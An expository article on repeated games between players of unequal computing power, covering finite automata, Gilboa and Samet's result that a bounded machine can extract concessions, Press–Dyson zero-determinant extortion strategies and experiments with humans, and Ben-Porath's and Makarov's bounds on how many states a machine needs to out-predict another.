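# Strategic interaction between agents of very unequal computational power

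## Games, machines and what it means to out-compute an opponent

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each party's result depends on what the other parties choose. Its textbook players have unlimited computing power, so they can list every option, trace every consequence and find the best reply to anything. Real players cannot do all this, and some are much more limited than others. Economists, cryptographers and the builders of poker, Go and chess programs have all studied what happens when two players have very unequal computing power. In some games the player who can compute more (the stronger player) takes everything available. In others the weaker player is safe, and in a few the weaker player does better because of its limitation. "Stronger" and "weaker" refer only to computing power, and the weaker player sometimes has the better bargaining position.

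### One-round games

A stage game is a single round in which two players simultaneously pick an action, and a table fixes what each earns for every pair of actions. In matching pennies, each player puts down a coin, heads or tails up. If the coins match, the first player wins 1 and the second loses 1; if they differ, the second wins 1 and the first loses 1. The game is zero-sum because one player's gain is always the other's loss.

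A best response is a strategy that gives the highest payoff against a given strategy of the opponent. The first player's best response to heads is heads, and the second player's is tails, so an opponent who knows which side the first player will show can always win. The first player can avoid certain loss by using a mixed strategy, which chooses at random with fixed probabilities. Suppose she shows heads with probability p. Her expected payoff is 2p − 1 if the opponent shows heads and 1 − 2p if the opponent shows tails. An opponent who knows p will pick whichever is lower, so she can guarantee an expected payoff of only −|2p − 1|. This is largest when p is one half, where it equals 0.

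This 0 is the value of the game, which is what a player can guarantee when allowed to randomize. Von Neumann proved in 1928 that the most the first player can guarantee herself equals the least the second player can hold her to. In *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, Conitzer (2016) adds that sophisticated players who meet repeatedly should expect to average the value, since whoever gets less can switch to a strategy that guarantees it.

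If the first player cannot flip a coin and must choose heads or tails outright, the guarantee drops from 0 to −1, because an opponent who always sees the choice first wins either way. This lower guarantee is the pure maxmin ("pure" because no chance is involved). Perfect prediction is therefore worth one unit per round in matching pennies. To gain that unit against a player who does flip a coin, the opponent must predict how the coin lands. An opponent who knows only that the first player flips a fair coin still averages 0, however much computing went into finding that out.

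There are games in which prediction is worth nothing, at least for one round. In the prisoner's dilemma two arrested friends must each decide whether to stay silent (cooperate) or inform on the other (defect). Fortnow and Whang, in *Optimality and Domination in Repeated Games with Bounded Players*, use these payoffs, with the row player's first:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
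| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Defect** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting earns 4 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. It is the best response to either move, so foreseeing the other's move does not change what a player does. Each player can guarantee 1 by defecting and cannot guarantee more by randomizing. Two players who reason this way get 1 each, though they would get 3 each if both cooperated.

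Fortnow and Whang point to a further difference between the two games that matters a good deal in repeated play. In matching pennies, a perfect predictor earns 1 whatever the opponent does. In the prisoner's dilemma, it can earn up to 4 if the opponent cooperates but only 1 if the opponent defects. A player of the prisoner's dilemma can therefore reward and punish even an opponent who predicts every move.

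### Repeated games

In a repeated game, the players play the same stage game over and over, and each sees what happened in earlier rounds. The usual score is the long-run average, which is the limit of the average payoff over the first T rounds as T grows. No finite stretch of play affects this score, so a player who loses a million rounds while studying the opponent and wins every round after that scores as if she had won from the start. This favours a stronger player who needs time to learn, and results that rest on it can look less impressive when the game is short. Fortnow and Whang also consider discounting, where later rounds count for less, and ask how many rounds a strategy needs to reach its long-run payoff.

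A strategy for a repeated game must name an action for every possible history, so the number of strategies grows extremely fast with the number of rounds. In *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata*, Neyman considers the hundred-round prisoner's dilemma, where writing down the number of strategies a player has would take more digits than there are letters in all the books in the world, so no person or computer chooses from the whole set.

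Repetition also lets sensible players cooperate. A player using the "grim" strategy cooperates until the other player defects, then defects for ever. Someone who defects against it gets 4 once and at most 1 in every later round, for a long-run average of at most 1, whereas steady cooperation would have given them 3. Two grim players therefore have no reason to deviate. The folk theorem generalises this result. In an endlessly repeated game scored by the average payoff, any combination of payoffs that the players can reach together, and that gives each at least what they could guarantee alone, is possible in equilibrium (a situation in which nobody gains by being the only one to switch strategy). The argument fails if everyone knows which round is the last. Both players will defect in the final round, so cooperating in the round before it gains them nothing, and the same reasoning applies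 to every earlier round.

### Commitment

In matching pennies it is a disaster to have one's move known in advance. Elsewhere it can be an asset, as a small game from Conitzer shows. The first player picks up or down, the second picks left or right:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| **Down** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

Up earns the first player one unit more than down, whether the second player chooses left or right. The second player therefore expects up and replies left, and both get 1. If the first player instead commits to down, visibly and irrevocably, before the second player moves, the second player's best response is right, and the first player gets 2.

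Announcing "down" would not be enough. The first player would still gain a unit by breaking her word, and the second player knows this, so he would play left anyway. Commitment means fixing one's strategy so that the opponent can only respond to it. The player who commits first is the Stackelberg leader, and the other is the follower. The standard example is a firm that sets its output before a competitor does.

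A leader who can commit to probabilities does better still. If she plays up with probability 0.49 and down with probability 0.51, the follower's best response is still right, which earns him 0.51 against 0.49 for left. Her expected payoff rises to 0.49 × 3 + 0.51 × 2 = 2.49, and it approaches 2.5 as the mix approaches half and half. This works only if the follower sees the probabilities but not the outcome of the draw. If he sees the outcome, she can get at most 2.

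In a zero-sum game, the best mixed commitment is the strategy that guarantees the value, so a leader who commits to flipping a fair coin in matching pennies neither gains nor loses by it. Leading is an advantage in games where the players' interests partly overlap, but the commitment must be credible. A simple device that can do only one thing can commit more credibly than a clever, flexible player, who has trouble convincing anyone that she will not reconsider. Itzhak Gilboa and Dov Samet used this idea in a result where the limited player gains the advantage over an unlimited one.

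### Finite automata

The standard model of such a device is the finite automaton. It has a fixed number of states, including a starting state, and each state sets a move. After every round, the current state and the opponent's move determine the next state. The size of an automaton is its number of states, and the complexity of a strategy is the size of the smallest automaton that can play it.

Tit-for-tat is a good first example. It cooperates in round one and afterwards copies the opponent's previous move, and it won the computer tournament that Robert Axelrod held in the early 1980s, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* recounts. Rubinstein (1986), in *Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, draws it as a machine with two states. State 1 cooperates and state 2 defects. From either state, the machine goes to state 1 if the opponent cooperated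 and to state 2 if the opponent defected. Here is a run against an opponent who defects in rounds two and three:

| Round | State | Machine | Opponent | Payoffs (machine, opponent) | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | cooperates | cooperates | 3, 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | cooperates | defects | 0, 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | defects | defects | 1, 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | defects | cooperates | 4, 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | cooperates | cooperates | 3, 3 | 1 |

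Each side ends with 11, whereas five rounds of mutual cooperation would have given each 15. If one rule is changed so that the machine stays in state 2 whatever the opponent does, it becomes the grim strategy, which also has two states. A machine that punishes a defection for exactly three rounds and then cooperates again needs four states, because it has to count the rounds of punishment.

When two finite automata play each other repeatedly, their play must eventually enter a loop. A two-state machine and a three-state machine have six possible pairs of states, so by the seventh round some pair must have occurred twice, and play repeats from there. Each machine's long-run average payoff is therefore its average payoff over the loop.

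An automaton of this kind is deterministic, but a player may draw one at random from all those of the permitted size before play begins. Ben-Porath (1991), in *Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, treats this random draw as the weaker player's means of defence. With two actions on each side, there are 64 ways to specify a two-state machine and about 10²³ ways to specify a ten-state one, though many of these behave identically.

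The economist Herbert Simon coined the term "bounded rationality" in the 1950s for decision-making with limited information and computation, but formal work on games between bounded players began in the 1980s. Aumann (1981), in *Survey of repeated games*, proposed modeling such players as finite automata or as players who recall only the last few rounds. Neyman and Rubinstein then took up automata independently. Neyman, in *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1985), found that limiting the size of the machines, even to a very high ceiling, can allow cooperation when the number of rounds is finite. Rubinstein let players choose the size themselves and assumed that they prefer the smaller of two machines with equal payoffs. Full cooperation is then no longer sustainable, because a threat that is never carried out takes up an unused state, which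 the players remove. Ben-Porath, Neyman's student, asked the question most relevant to unequal players in a paper he first wrote in 1986, which was how much larger one machine must be before its owner profits.

### What "more computing power" can mean

In the most literal sense, out-computing an opponent means having a larger machine. Suppose the weaker player's automaton repeats heads, heads, tails in matching pennies. An opponent who knows this can beat it in every round with another three-state machine. An opponent who does not know which machine she faces must find out during play, which takes far more states. Ben-Porath's result shows that a polynomial advantage in size does not help her in the long run, but a sufficiently large exponential one lets her win nearly every round. Fortnow and Whang rank automata lowest in a hierarchy of strategies. Above them are the strategies that a computer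 can carry out in polynomial time (the time needed for each move grows no faster than some fixed power of the round number), then all those a computer can carry out, then every strategy that exists.

Having more time to choose a strategy is a different advantage from being able to run a more complex one. Ben-Porath distinguishes the complexity of a strategy from the complexity of selecting it, and his model covers only the first, since his players can consider every machine up to the size limit without any limit on the computation this takes. He suggests that one can read the model as having unlimited players with limited devices. A strategy can be easy to choose but hard to run, or the reverse. "Copy what the opponent did ten rounds ago" takes a moment to choose, but the machine must hold the last ten moves and so needs 1,024 states. An equilibrium strategy for a one-round game is a short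 list of probabilities that anyone can follow with a random number table, but finding it can be very hard. Conitzer reports that efficient methods exist for zero-sum games and for finding the best mixed commitment in any two-player game given as a table. Nobody has an efficient method for finding equilibria of general two-player games, and most researchers no longer expect one. An advantage in choosing a strategy is therefore easier to erase than an advantage in running one, since a weaker player can sometimes be given the finished strategy.

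Random bits are also a resource, though not computing power in the everyday sense. Playing a thousand rounds of matching pennies safely takes a thousand fair coin flips. A player with only a hundred must choose the remaining moves by some rule, which a strong enough opponent may discover. Randomness matters more than computing power in this game, because a computationally weak player with enough private random bits can guarantee its value against any opponent.

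Last, a player may be able to simulate her opponent by running his decision procedure and seeing his move before she chooses her own. This takes the procedure itself, or a good enough copy, as well as speed. If the opponent uses no chance, simulation reveals his actual move and pushes him down to the pure maxmin. If he flips a coin she cannot see, simulation gives her only the odds, and in a zero-sum game he can still secure the value. In a game like Conitzer's, a player whose procedure the other side can run has in effect moved first and in plain view, which makes him the Stackelberg leader and the stronger player the follower.

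## A fixed machine that extracts concessions from an unlimited opponent

Gilboa and Samet (1989), in *Bounded Versus Unbounded Rationality*, examined a repeated game between a weak player, who must use a finite automaton, and an unlimited opponent, who may use any strategy. The weak player can choose an automaton of any size, but it must be connected, meaning that from any state, some series of the opponent's moves leads to any other state.

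According to the abstract of Gilboa and Samet's paper, the unlimited player has a dominant strategy, one that does as well as possible against every connected automaton, and in some games the weaker player can use this fact to "blackmail" him. In a zero-sum game, however, the unlimited player can push any finite automaton down to its pure maxmin. The 1987 working paper had the subtitle "the strength of weakness", which was changed to "The Tyranny of the Weak" on publication.

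### One strategy that is best against every connected machine

Against an unknown automaton, a dominant strategy has to be a procedure for learning, unlike in the one-round prisoner's dilemma, where it is to defect. One such procedure works in stages. In stage m, the unlimited player assumes that the machine has at most m states, which leaves finitely many candidates. Whenever two candidates fit the play so far but would respond differently to some series of moves, he plays that series and eliminates at least one. Once all the remaining candidates would behave identically from then on, he finds the loop of moves that earns him the most against them. He plays this loop for far longer than the testing in the next stage will take, then begins stage m + 1. If no candidate survives, he goes to the next stage at once.

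Once m reaches the machine's true size, he identifies the machine correctly from then on. Testing takes up a share of the rounds that shrinks to zero, so his long-run average payoff is the highest the machine allows. Fortnow and Whang, who restate the theorem, add that a computer program can play a dominant strategy, though the strategy in the proof needs an exponential number of rounds to approach its long-run payoff.

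This works only if no experiment does permanent damage, which is why the machine must be connected. Suppose two machines in the prisoner's dilemma both defect in round one. Machine A then cooperates for ever if the opponent's first move was cooperation, and otherwise defects for ever. Machine B does the reverse. An opponent who makes the right first move can then earn 4 a round by defecting against a permanent cooperator, while one who makes the wrong first move earns at most 1. He must choose that move before seeing any of the machine's moves, so no strategy is best against both machines. Fortnow and Whang call strategies that can punish one early move for ever "vengeful". The grim strategy is vengeful because no path leads out of its punishing state.

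Fortnow and Whang keep vengeful machines in the game and relax the definition of success instead. They allow the unlimited player a "grace period" at the start, and afterwards compare his result only with those of strategies that made the same moves during it. Under this definition, he has an "eventually dominant" strategy against every finite automaton. He first steers the machine into a group of states that it cannot leave and in which every state can be reached from every other, and then proceeds as before. It is a much weaker standard, though, since a player who opened wrongly against machine A and now gets 1 a round for ever counts as playing optimally.

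### Zero-sum games

Vengeance is no obstacle when the game is zero-sum, because the unlimited player only has to predict the machine's next move. He can list all finite automata in order of size and base each prediction on the first one that fits the play so far. Each wrong prediction eliminates a candidate, and the true machine has a finite position in the list, so he makes only finitely many wrong predictions. After the last one, he predicts every move correctly and chooses the reply that is worst for the machine, which therefore gets at most its pure maxmin in each round.

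In matching pennies, this means that the machine eventually loses 1 in every round. A larger machine only takes longer to beat. Threats do not help it either, since the opponent foresees any change in its behaviour. The result concerns deterministic machines, not ones that flip a private coin in every round.

### Blackmail in the prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma the machine has something to offer and something to withhold. The following machine is an illustration that uses Fortnow and Whang's payoffs and is not taken from Gilboa and Samet. It has six states:

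| State | Machine's move | Next state if the opponent cooperates | Next state if the opponent defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | defects | 2 | 6 |
| 2 | defects | 3 | 6 |
| 3 | defects | 4 | 6 |
| 4 | cooperates | 5 | 6 |
| 5 | cooperates | 1 | 6 |
| 6 | defects | 1 | 6 |

As long as the opponent cooperates, the machine repeats a loop of three defections and two cooperations. Any defection sends it to state 6, where it defects until the opponent cooperates once, and then the loop starts again. Every state leads to state 6 and from there back to all the others, so the machine is connected. An opponent who has worked this out can compare his options:

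| What the unlimited player does | His average payoff | The machine's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 6/5 = 1.20 | 18/5 = 3.60 |
| Defects in state 5, then cooperates once to restart the loop | 7/6 ≈ 1.17 | 19/6 ≈ 3.17 |
| Defects in state 4, then cooperates once to restart the loop | 4/5 = 0.80 | 16/5 = 3.20 |
| Always defects | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The opponent cooperates in every round, even though the machine defects in three out of five, because no other plan earns him more than 7/6. The machine gets 3.60, more than the 3 it would get from constant mutual cooperation. The opponent gets only 0.20 more than he could guarantee by always defecting.

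Defecting in state 5 earns him one extra unit but adds a round in which he cooperates and gets nothing, so it benefits him only if his average is already below 1. The same reasoning shows how much other machines of this kind can extract. A three-state machine that alternates between defecting and cooperating, with one state for punishment, gets 3.50 and leaves him 1.50. A nine-state machine with five defections and three cooperations in its loop gets 3.625 and leaves him 1.125. No such machine can get more than 11/3, about 3.67, because at that point he would do equally well by always defecting. A very small machine can therefore get most of the available gain.

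### Why the weakness works as commitment

Suppose the weaker player followed the same plan by choice and could drop it whenever she liked. Her opponent might hold out by defecting for a long time. He would lose 0.20 a round compared with complying, and she would lose 2.60. She would probably offer better terms before long, and he would expect her to. The machine has no state in which it offers better terms, so holding out gains him nothing.

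The machine's owner relies on her opponent's ability to find the best response. Since he has a dominant strategy, she doesn't need to guess what he believes about her or how he will reason. She can work out the best response to each machine and choose the machine whose best response suits her. That makes her the Stackelberg leader, as in Conitzer's small game.

Two unlimited players could also end up with payoffs of 3.60 and 1.20. Both payoffs exceed 1, so by the folk theorem the pair is a possible equilibrium outcome, as are 3 each and the reverse, 1.20 and 3.60. The machine determines which of these outcomes the players get.

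The outcome depends on the order in which the players choose. If the unlimited player could visibly fix his strategy first, he might choose grim. The owner's best reply would be a machine that cooperates, and each player would earn 3. He might also choose the six-state plan himself and earn the 3.60. If both players fix that plan at the same time, both machines open with a defection, move to state 6 and defect forever, earning 1 each.

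The opponent also has to discover how the machine behaves. The six-state machine first cooperates only after he has cooperated three times in a row without reward. If he gives up after two attempts, he and the owner will each get 1 a round. The theory avoids this difficulty by counting only long-run payoffs. The forgiving state 6 helps the owner because, if the machine punished the first defection for ever, an opponent who was only experimenting would trigger the punishment and both sides would be stuck at 1.

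The argument also depends on the automaton's limits. Fortnow and Whang show that in the prisoner's dilemma some polynomial-time strategies have no best response, even after a grace period. The owner of such a program could not count on a predictable reply. Finally, the opponent must care only about his own payoff, since he gives up very little by refusing. A player who resented the terms could reduce the machine's payoff by thirteen units for every one he lost.

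### Extortion with a memory of one round

An even simpler machine can extract concessions if it can randomize its moves. William Press, a computer scientist and biologist, and the physicist Freeman Dyson found a family of strategies that base each move only on the previous round, yet fix a relation between the two players' scores. Their paper, *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* (2012), uses slightly different payoffs from those above: 5 for defecting against a cooperator, 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating against a defector.

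Suppose player X wants to earn, above the mutual-defection payoff of 1, three times what her opponent Y earns above it. After each round she subtracts 1 from each player's payoff, then subtracts three times Y's result from her own. She divides this difference by 26 and, if she has just cooperated, adds 1. The result is her probability of cooperating in the next round.

| Last round | X's payoff above 1 | Y's payoff above 1 | Imbalance | Probability that X cooperates next |
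|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 2 | 2 | −4 | 1 − 4/26 = 11/13 |
| Only X cooperated | −1 | 4 | −13 | 1 − 13/26 = 1/2 |
| Only Y cooperated | 4 | −1 | 7 | 0 + 7/26 = 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These are the four probabilities in Press and Dyson's numerical example. Press and Dyson prove the general result with determinants, hence the name "zero-determinant strategies", but adding up the changes in X's moves also shows why it holds. If cooperation counts as 1 and defection as 0, X's move changes from one round to the next by an average of one twenty-sixth of the imbalance. Over any number of rounds these changes add up to at most 1 in either direction, because her first and last moves are each 0 or 1. The expected total imbalance therefore never exceeds 26 in size, and its average per round approaches zero as the game goes on. In the long run, X's average payoff exceeds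 1 by three times as much as Y's does, whatever Y does.

Y can still choose how large the two scores are. If he always defects, both get 1. Each step towards cooperation raises his own score, and raises hers three times as much. He does best by always cooperating, which gives X about 3.73 and Y about 1.91. With a factor of five instead of three, they get 3.94 and 1.59. As the factor grows without limit, X's best score approaches 13/3, but Y's approaches 1, so he has less and less reason to cooperate. With these payoffs, the looping machines of the previous example have the same ceiling of 13/3.

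Other strategies in the same family fix Y's score at a chosen level between 1 and 3. If X cooperates with probabilities 3/4, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4 after the four outcomes in the table's order, Y averages 2 whatever he does. Press and Dyson show that X cannot fix her own score in this way.

Press and Dyson also claim that a longer memory gives Y no advantage. For any strategy that Y bases on a long history, some strategy based only on the history he shares with X would leave both players' scores unchanged. X reacts only to the last round, so the rest of Y's memory affects her only through how often he cooperates after each outcome, and a player without that memory could cooperate equally often. They conclude that the player with the shortest memory "in effect sets the rules of the game".

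However, the equivalent short strategy depends on what X is playing, so one long-memory strategy of Y's may correspond to different short ones against different opponents. A player who does not know his opponent's strategy still needs memory to learn it. The result also does not protect a predictable player in matching pennies. If X alternated heads and tails, an opponent who remembered one round would beat her in every round after the first. The theorem does establish that once Y knows X's one-round strategy, remembering more than one round does not improve his reply.

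How Y should respond depends on whether X might change. Press and Dyson distinguish a player who only adjusts his strategy to raise his own score from one who has a "theory of mind", meaning he believes X can change her strategy in response to him. In ten simulations with a factor of five, they let Y take small steps that each raised his score. X reached her maximum score in all ten, and in a much larger number of further runs, though they had no proof that this always happens. A player with a theory of mind faces something closer to the ultimatum game, where one side proposes a division and the other can accept it or leave both with nothing. He may refuse in the hope that X will lower her demand. If X has fixed her strategy, refusing gains him nothing and lowers his score, which is also the position of the unlimited player facing Gilboa and Samet's automaton.

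Extortioners do badly against each other. Neither cooperates after mutual defection, so two of them soon get stuck defecting, earning 1 each per round. In populations where successful strategies spread, more cooperative strategies can therefore invade. *The Art of War*, a study of strategies with longer memories, describes work by Adami and Hintze in which zero-determinant strategies were unstable in general but could succeed if players were able to identify their opponents. Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024), in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, ran 195 strategies through thousands of computer tournaments and found none that did well in every setting.

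### People facing extortionate programs

Experiments have put people up against a program that remembers only the previous round, making them the more capable player. *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014) reports an experiment in which 60 first-year biology students in Kiel and Hamburg each played 60 rounds against one of four programs. They earned €0.50, €0.30, €0.10 or nothing a round, which is Press and Dyson's payoff table in ten-cent units. The experimenters did not tell the students how long the game would last or whether their opponent was a person.

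Two of the programs were extortionate. The strong one used Press and Dyson's factor of three, so for every cent the program earned above €0.10, the student earned a third of a cent above it. With the mild one, the student earned two thirds of a cent. The two generous programs used the mutual-cooperation payoff of €0.30 as their baseline and took the larger share of any shortfall. Against all four, a student would have maximised expected earnings by cooperating in every round.

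| Program | Students | Program's average per round |
|---|---|---|
| Strong extortion | 16 | €0.192 |
| Mild extortion | 14 | €0.208 |
| Mild generosity | 14 | €0.235 |
| Strong generosity | 16 | €0.237 |

The extortionate programs beat the students they played. Students facing strong extortion took home €17.65 on average, made up of a €10 fee for turning up and about €0.13 a round. But the strong extortioner earned only about half of the roughly €0.37 a round that full cooperation would have given it. As a group, the generous programs earned over 18% more than the extortionate ones.

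The difference came from how often the students cooperated. They did so in 34.2% of rounds against extortion and 67.7% against generosity, and the gap widened over time. Between the first and last ten rounds, cooperation with the generous programs rose from 53.0% to 76.0%, while cooperation with the extortionate ones went from 30.3% to 39.7%, a statistically insignificant change. In the last ten rounds, a third of the students facing extortion never cooperated, compared with one student in thirty facing generosity. Among students facing strong extortion, a cooperation rate 10% lower was associated with a loss of €0.011 a round for the student and €0.029 for the program.

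Hilbe and colleagues interpret this as punishment motivated by fairness. They reject the simpler explanation that students had too little time to learn, because the generous programs were equally complex and offered similar incentives. More than half the students also said in a questionnaire that equality had affected their decisions. But habit may explain part of the result. Students cooperated 81.1% of the time after the program had cooperated and 22.0% of the time otherwise. Someone who copies the program's last move, without any thought of fairness, will cooperate fully with a program that starts by cooperating and never defects after mutual cooperation, but much less with one that starts by defecting.

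A refusal also makes more sense if the opponent might relent. Milinski (2021), in *Extortion a prosocial strategy*, points out that disciplining a greedy partner cannot bring later benefits in a one-shot ultimatum game but may do so when the game continues. The students in Kiel and Hamburg could not know that their opponent would never change. A later set of experiments, reported in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, removed that uncertainty. When people knew they were playing a computer and the game was long enough, the extortionate strategy earned more than the generous one. After a period of learning, people cooperated about equally with both, and more than half of the extortionate players ended with an average above the mutual-cooperation payoff. These results are much closer to the theory and suggest that people resist a fixed extortioner mainly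 while they are still learning or think resistance might work, though the two experiments differed in length as well as in what the players knew.

Extortion also occurs between people, where it depends on what the extortioner stands to gain and how easily the partner can retaliate. D’Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021), in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, report that some people extract more from others than mutual cooperation would pay. Hilbe, Hagel and Milinski (2016), in *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, gave some players more power than others and found a substantial net gain from extortion. Becks and Milinski, in *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, paid a bonus to whichever player finished ahead. Extortioners then refused to soften and their partners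 gave in, but the partners' occasional resistance reduced the extortioners' earnings enough that extortion was worthwhile only with the bonus. Without the bonus, players used the generous strategy.

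## Matching pennies between a small automaton and a much larger one

In matching pennies, the weaker player cannot extract concessions, and an unlimited opponent eventually beats any deterministic machine she picks. Ben-Porath (1993) studied what happens when the opponent is also limited to a finite automaton, though a larger one, and the weaker player chooses hers at random.

Suppose the weaker player's machine has n states. The stronger player wins a round when the coins match, so he wins by predicting her move. Both choose their machines before play starts, and the score is the long-run average payoff. She gets −1, her pure maxmin payoff, if he predicts every move, and 0, the value of matching pennies, if he does no better than chance.

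### Guess, play and switch when refuted

A stronger player who knew her machine would need only n states himself. For each of her states, his machine has a state that plays the best response to her move there. Her next state depends on his move, which he knows, so he can design his machine to go to the corresponding state each round and stay in step with hers forever.

If he does not know her machine, he can list every machine with n states and play against the first one that fits the moves so far, as the unlimited player did. After a lost round, he works out which state the new candidate would now be in and continues from there. Suppose the list begins with "always heads", then "heads, tails, repeated", then "heads, heads, tails, repeated", and the third is the true one. He plays heads, wins two rounds and loses the third, when she plays tails. He skips the second machine because it would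 have played tails in round two, moves to the third, and never loses again.

An unlimited player can remember the list of candidate opponents, but a finite automaton has no memory apart from its current state, so it needs a separate block of n states for each candidate. If the weaker player has k possible moves and the stronger player h, there are n ways to choose a candidate's starting state, kⁿ ways to assign moves to its states and n^(nh) ways to assign the next states. With n states in each block, the machine has n²·kⁿ·n^(nh) states in total. Ben-Porath's first theorem states that a single machine of this size holds every n-state opponent to the pure maxmin.

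In matching pennies, where k and h are both 2, the formula becomes n^(2n+2)·2ⁿ. For n = 1 it gives two states. Two states are enough because the weaker player can only always play heads or always play tails, and a machine that plays heads until it sees tails, then plays tails, beats both. For n = 10 the formula gives about 10²⁵ states.

The random draw does not help the weaker player, because the same large machine beats every automaton she could draw. But the machine may take a very long time to start winning every round. Each round it loses eliminates at least one candidate for her automaton, and with ten states there are about 10²⁴ candidates, so the proof guarantees only that it loses fewer than 10²⁴ rounds before then.

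### A random loop as a defence

Ben-Porath's main theorem covers opponents whose advantage is smaller. Suppose the smaller machine has n states and the larger has Q(n). If the ratio of log Q(n) to n goes to zero as n grows, the value of the repeated game tends to the value of the stage game. The condition holds when Q(n) is any fixed power of n, or even 2 raised to the square root of n, so a player with a thousand states is at little disadvantage against one with a million.

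Her defence is simple. Before play begins she flips a fair coin n times and builds a machine that shows those n results in order, then starts again from the beginning. The machine ignores everything her opponent does. (In other zero-sum games she draws the n moves from her best mixed strategy for the stage game.)

On the first pass through the loop, she is as safe as someone flipping a coin in every round. On later passes she is at risk because the sequence repeats and the opponent has already seen it. But everything he has learned must be stored in the state his machine is in when the next pass begins. From then on, the machine's moves depend only on that state and the flips so far in that pass, and each move comes before the flip it has to match.

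Ben-Porath fixes one possible starting state for the larger machine and asks how well it would do from there over n fair flips. Some sequences favor the machine, but the chance that it wins well over half the rounds falls exponentially in n. For n = 1,000, the chance that it wins at least 60% is about 1.4 in 10 billion. He then adds up these chances over all the states the machine could be in. With a million states, the total is still only about 1 in 7,000. So nearly every sequence she might draw keeps the opponent below 60% from all of his states, and therefore in every pass of the loop, however long the game lasts.

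A polynomial advantage in size is not enough, because it multiplies the chance of success by only a polynomial factor, while that chance shrinks exponentially in n. At n = 10,000, the chance of winning 60% of rounds from a given state is around 10⁻⁸⁹. For an opponent with n¹⁰ = 10⁴⁰ states, the chance that any of them achieves this is therefore at most about 10⁻⁴⁹.

This defence works only if she keeps the draw secret, because an opponent who knows her machine needs only n states to beat it. She no longer needs secrecy if her machine is sufficiently larger than his. Neyman shows that if his machine has size m and n is much larger than m log m, some fixed sequence of n moves guarantees her close to the value of the game, even if he chooses his machine after seeing the sequence.

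### The size needed to predict every move

These two theorems leave a wide gap between sizes whose logarithm is small compared with n and sizes of about n^(2n). Neyman's survey narrows this gap with a machine made of many blocks of n states. Each block contains a random sequence of n predictions and a randomly chosen point in the block to which the machine returns after the last prediction. A wrong prediction sends the machine to the next block.

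All n predictions in a block are right with probability 1/2ⁿ. By the end of the block, the weaker player's machine must have returned to a state it was in earlier in the block, since it has only n states. When the predictions are all right, there is a chance of at least 1/n that the block's return point matches that earlier state, which puts the two machines in a loop where the stronger player wins every round. Each block therefore succeeds with probability at least 1/(n·2ⁿ), and the chance that 5n·2ⁿ blocks all fail is less than 1%. For n = 10, that takes 51,200 blocks of 10 states each, or 512,000 states, compared with 10²⁵ in Ben-Porath's construction.

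Neyman and Spencer (2008), in *Complexity and Effective Prediction*, then found the exact threshold. The player with the larger machine, of size m, can predict effectively, whatever the payoffs of the stage game, if and only if the lower limit of (log m)/n, as n grows, is at least the logarithm of the smaller of k and h. In matching pennies, this means he needs roughly 2ⁿ states. The smaller number matters because he needs to know only which of his replies is best, so with two replies against a player with ten moves, he needs about 2ⁿ states, not 10ⁿ.

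The weaker player's payoff in matching pennies changes little across the threshold. It tends to −1 when the stronger player has 2.001ⁿ states and stays slightly above −1 when the stronger player has 1.999ⁿ.

The threshold applies to a player who may choose his machine at random and needs only to win almost every round on average. Ben-Porath's first theorem concerns a stricter goal, a single deterministic machine that beats every n-state opponent. Makarov (2020), in *Playing odds and evens with finite automata*, shows that a machine whose number of states is 2ⁿ times a polynomial in n suffices for this too, where beating an opponent means winning all but finitely many rounds.

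Makarov's improvement works because a player who intends to win every round does not need to know how her machine behaves after it wins one. He needs only the path it follows while losing, a sequence of moves that eventually enters a loop. For n = 10 states, there are at most about 20,000 such paths, compared with 10²⁴ machines. But once he loses a round, he can no longer work out which state her machine is in, because he does not know how it behaves after a win.

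Makarov gets round this by repetition. The large machine contains many copies of every path in a random order, and each loss moves it on to the next copy. Whatever state the weaker player's machine is in, the path from that state is among the copies, and each new copy has some chance of being the path for the current state. With enough copies, the chance that a random order fails against a given machine is smaller than one divided by the number of machines. The chance that it fails against at least one of them is then below one, so some order must beat them all. The constants in the proof give roughly 900 million states for n = 10. The proof covers only matching pennies, but Makarov conjectures that the argument extends to other zero-sum games.

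He also proves that about 2ⁿ states are necessary. Consider machines that cycle through their n states, playing a fixed pattern of heads and tails. To beat one of them forever, the larger machine must end up in a loop that repeats the same pattern. Two loops with different patterns cannot share a state, because a machine that keeps winning can continue in only one way from any given state. For n = 10 there are 99 patterns that are not repetitions of a shorter one, counting rotations of a pattern as the same. Each needs its own loop of at least ten states, so a machine that beats them all needs at least 990.

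| What the stronger player knows about the n-state machine | States that are enough to beat it | For n = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | n | 10 |
| Everything except its starting state | n² | 100 |
| Only its size (Makarov) | 2ⁿ times a polynomial | about 900 million |
| Only its size (Ben-Porath) | n^(2n+2)·2ⁿ | about 10²⁵ |

The n² in the second row may be larger than necessary. Makarov's computations for machines of up to four states suggest that n states might be enough, though he calls this evidence fickle.

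An exponential gap does not make a machine of moderate size completely safe, because a computer with b bits of memory has 2^b states. A machine that can remember 300 flips has 2³⁰⁰ states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, and any phone can do that. Even Ben-Porath's 10²⁵ states fit into 84 bits. The computer also doesn't have to store the table of transitions if it can compute the next state when needed. The weaker player in this model therefore has a long fixed list of moves and almost no working memory, while the stronger player has enough memory to write the list down. The number of states does not determine whether the stronger player can learn the list in reasonable time when the weaker player's machine also reacts to his moves.

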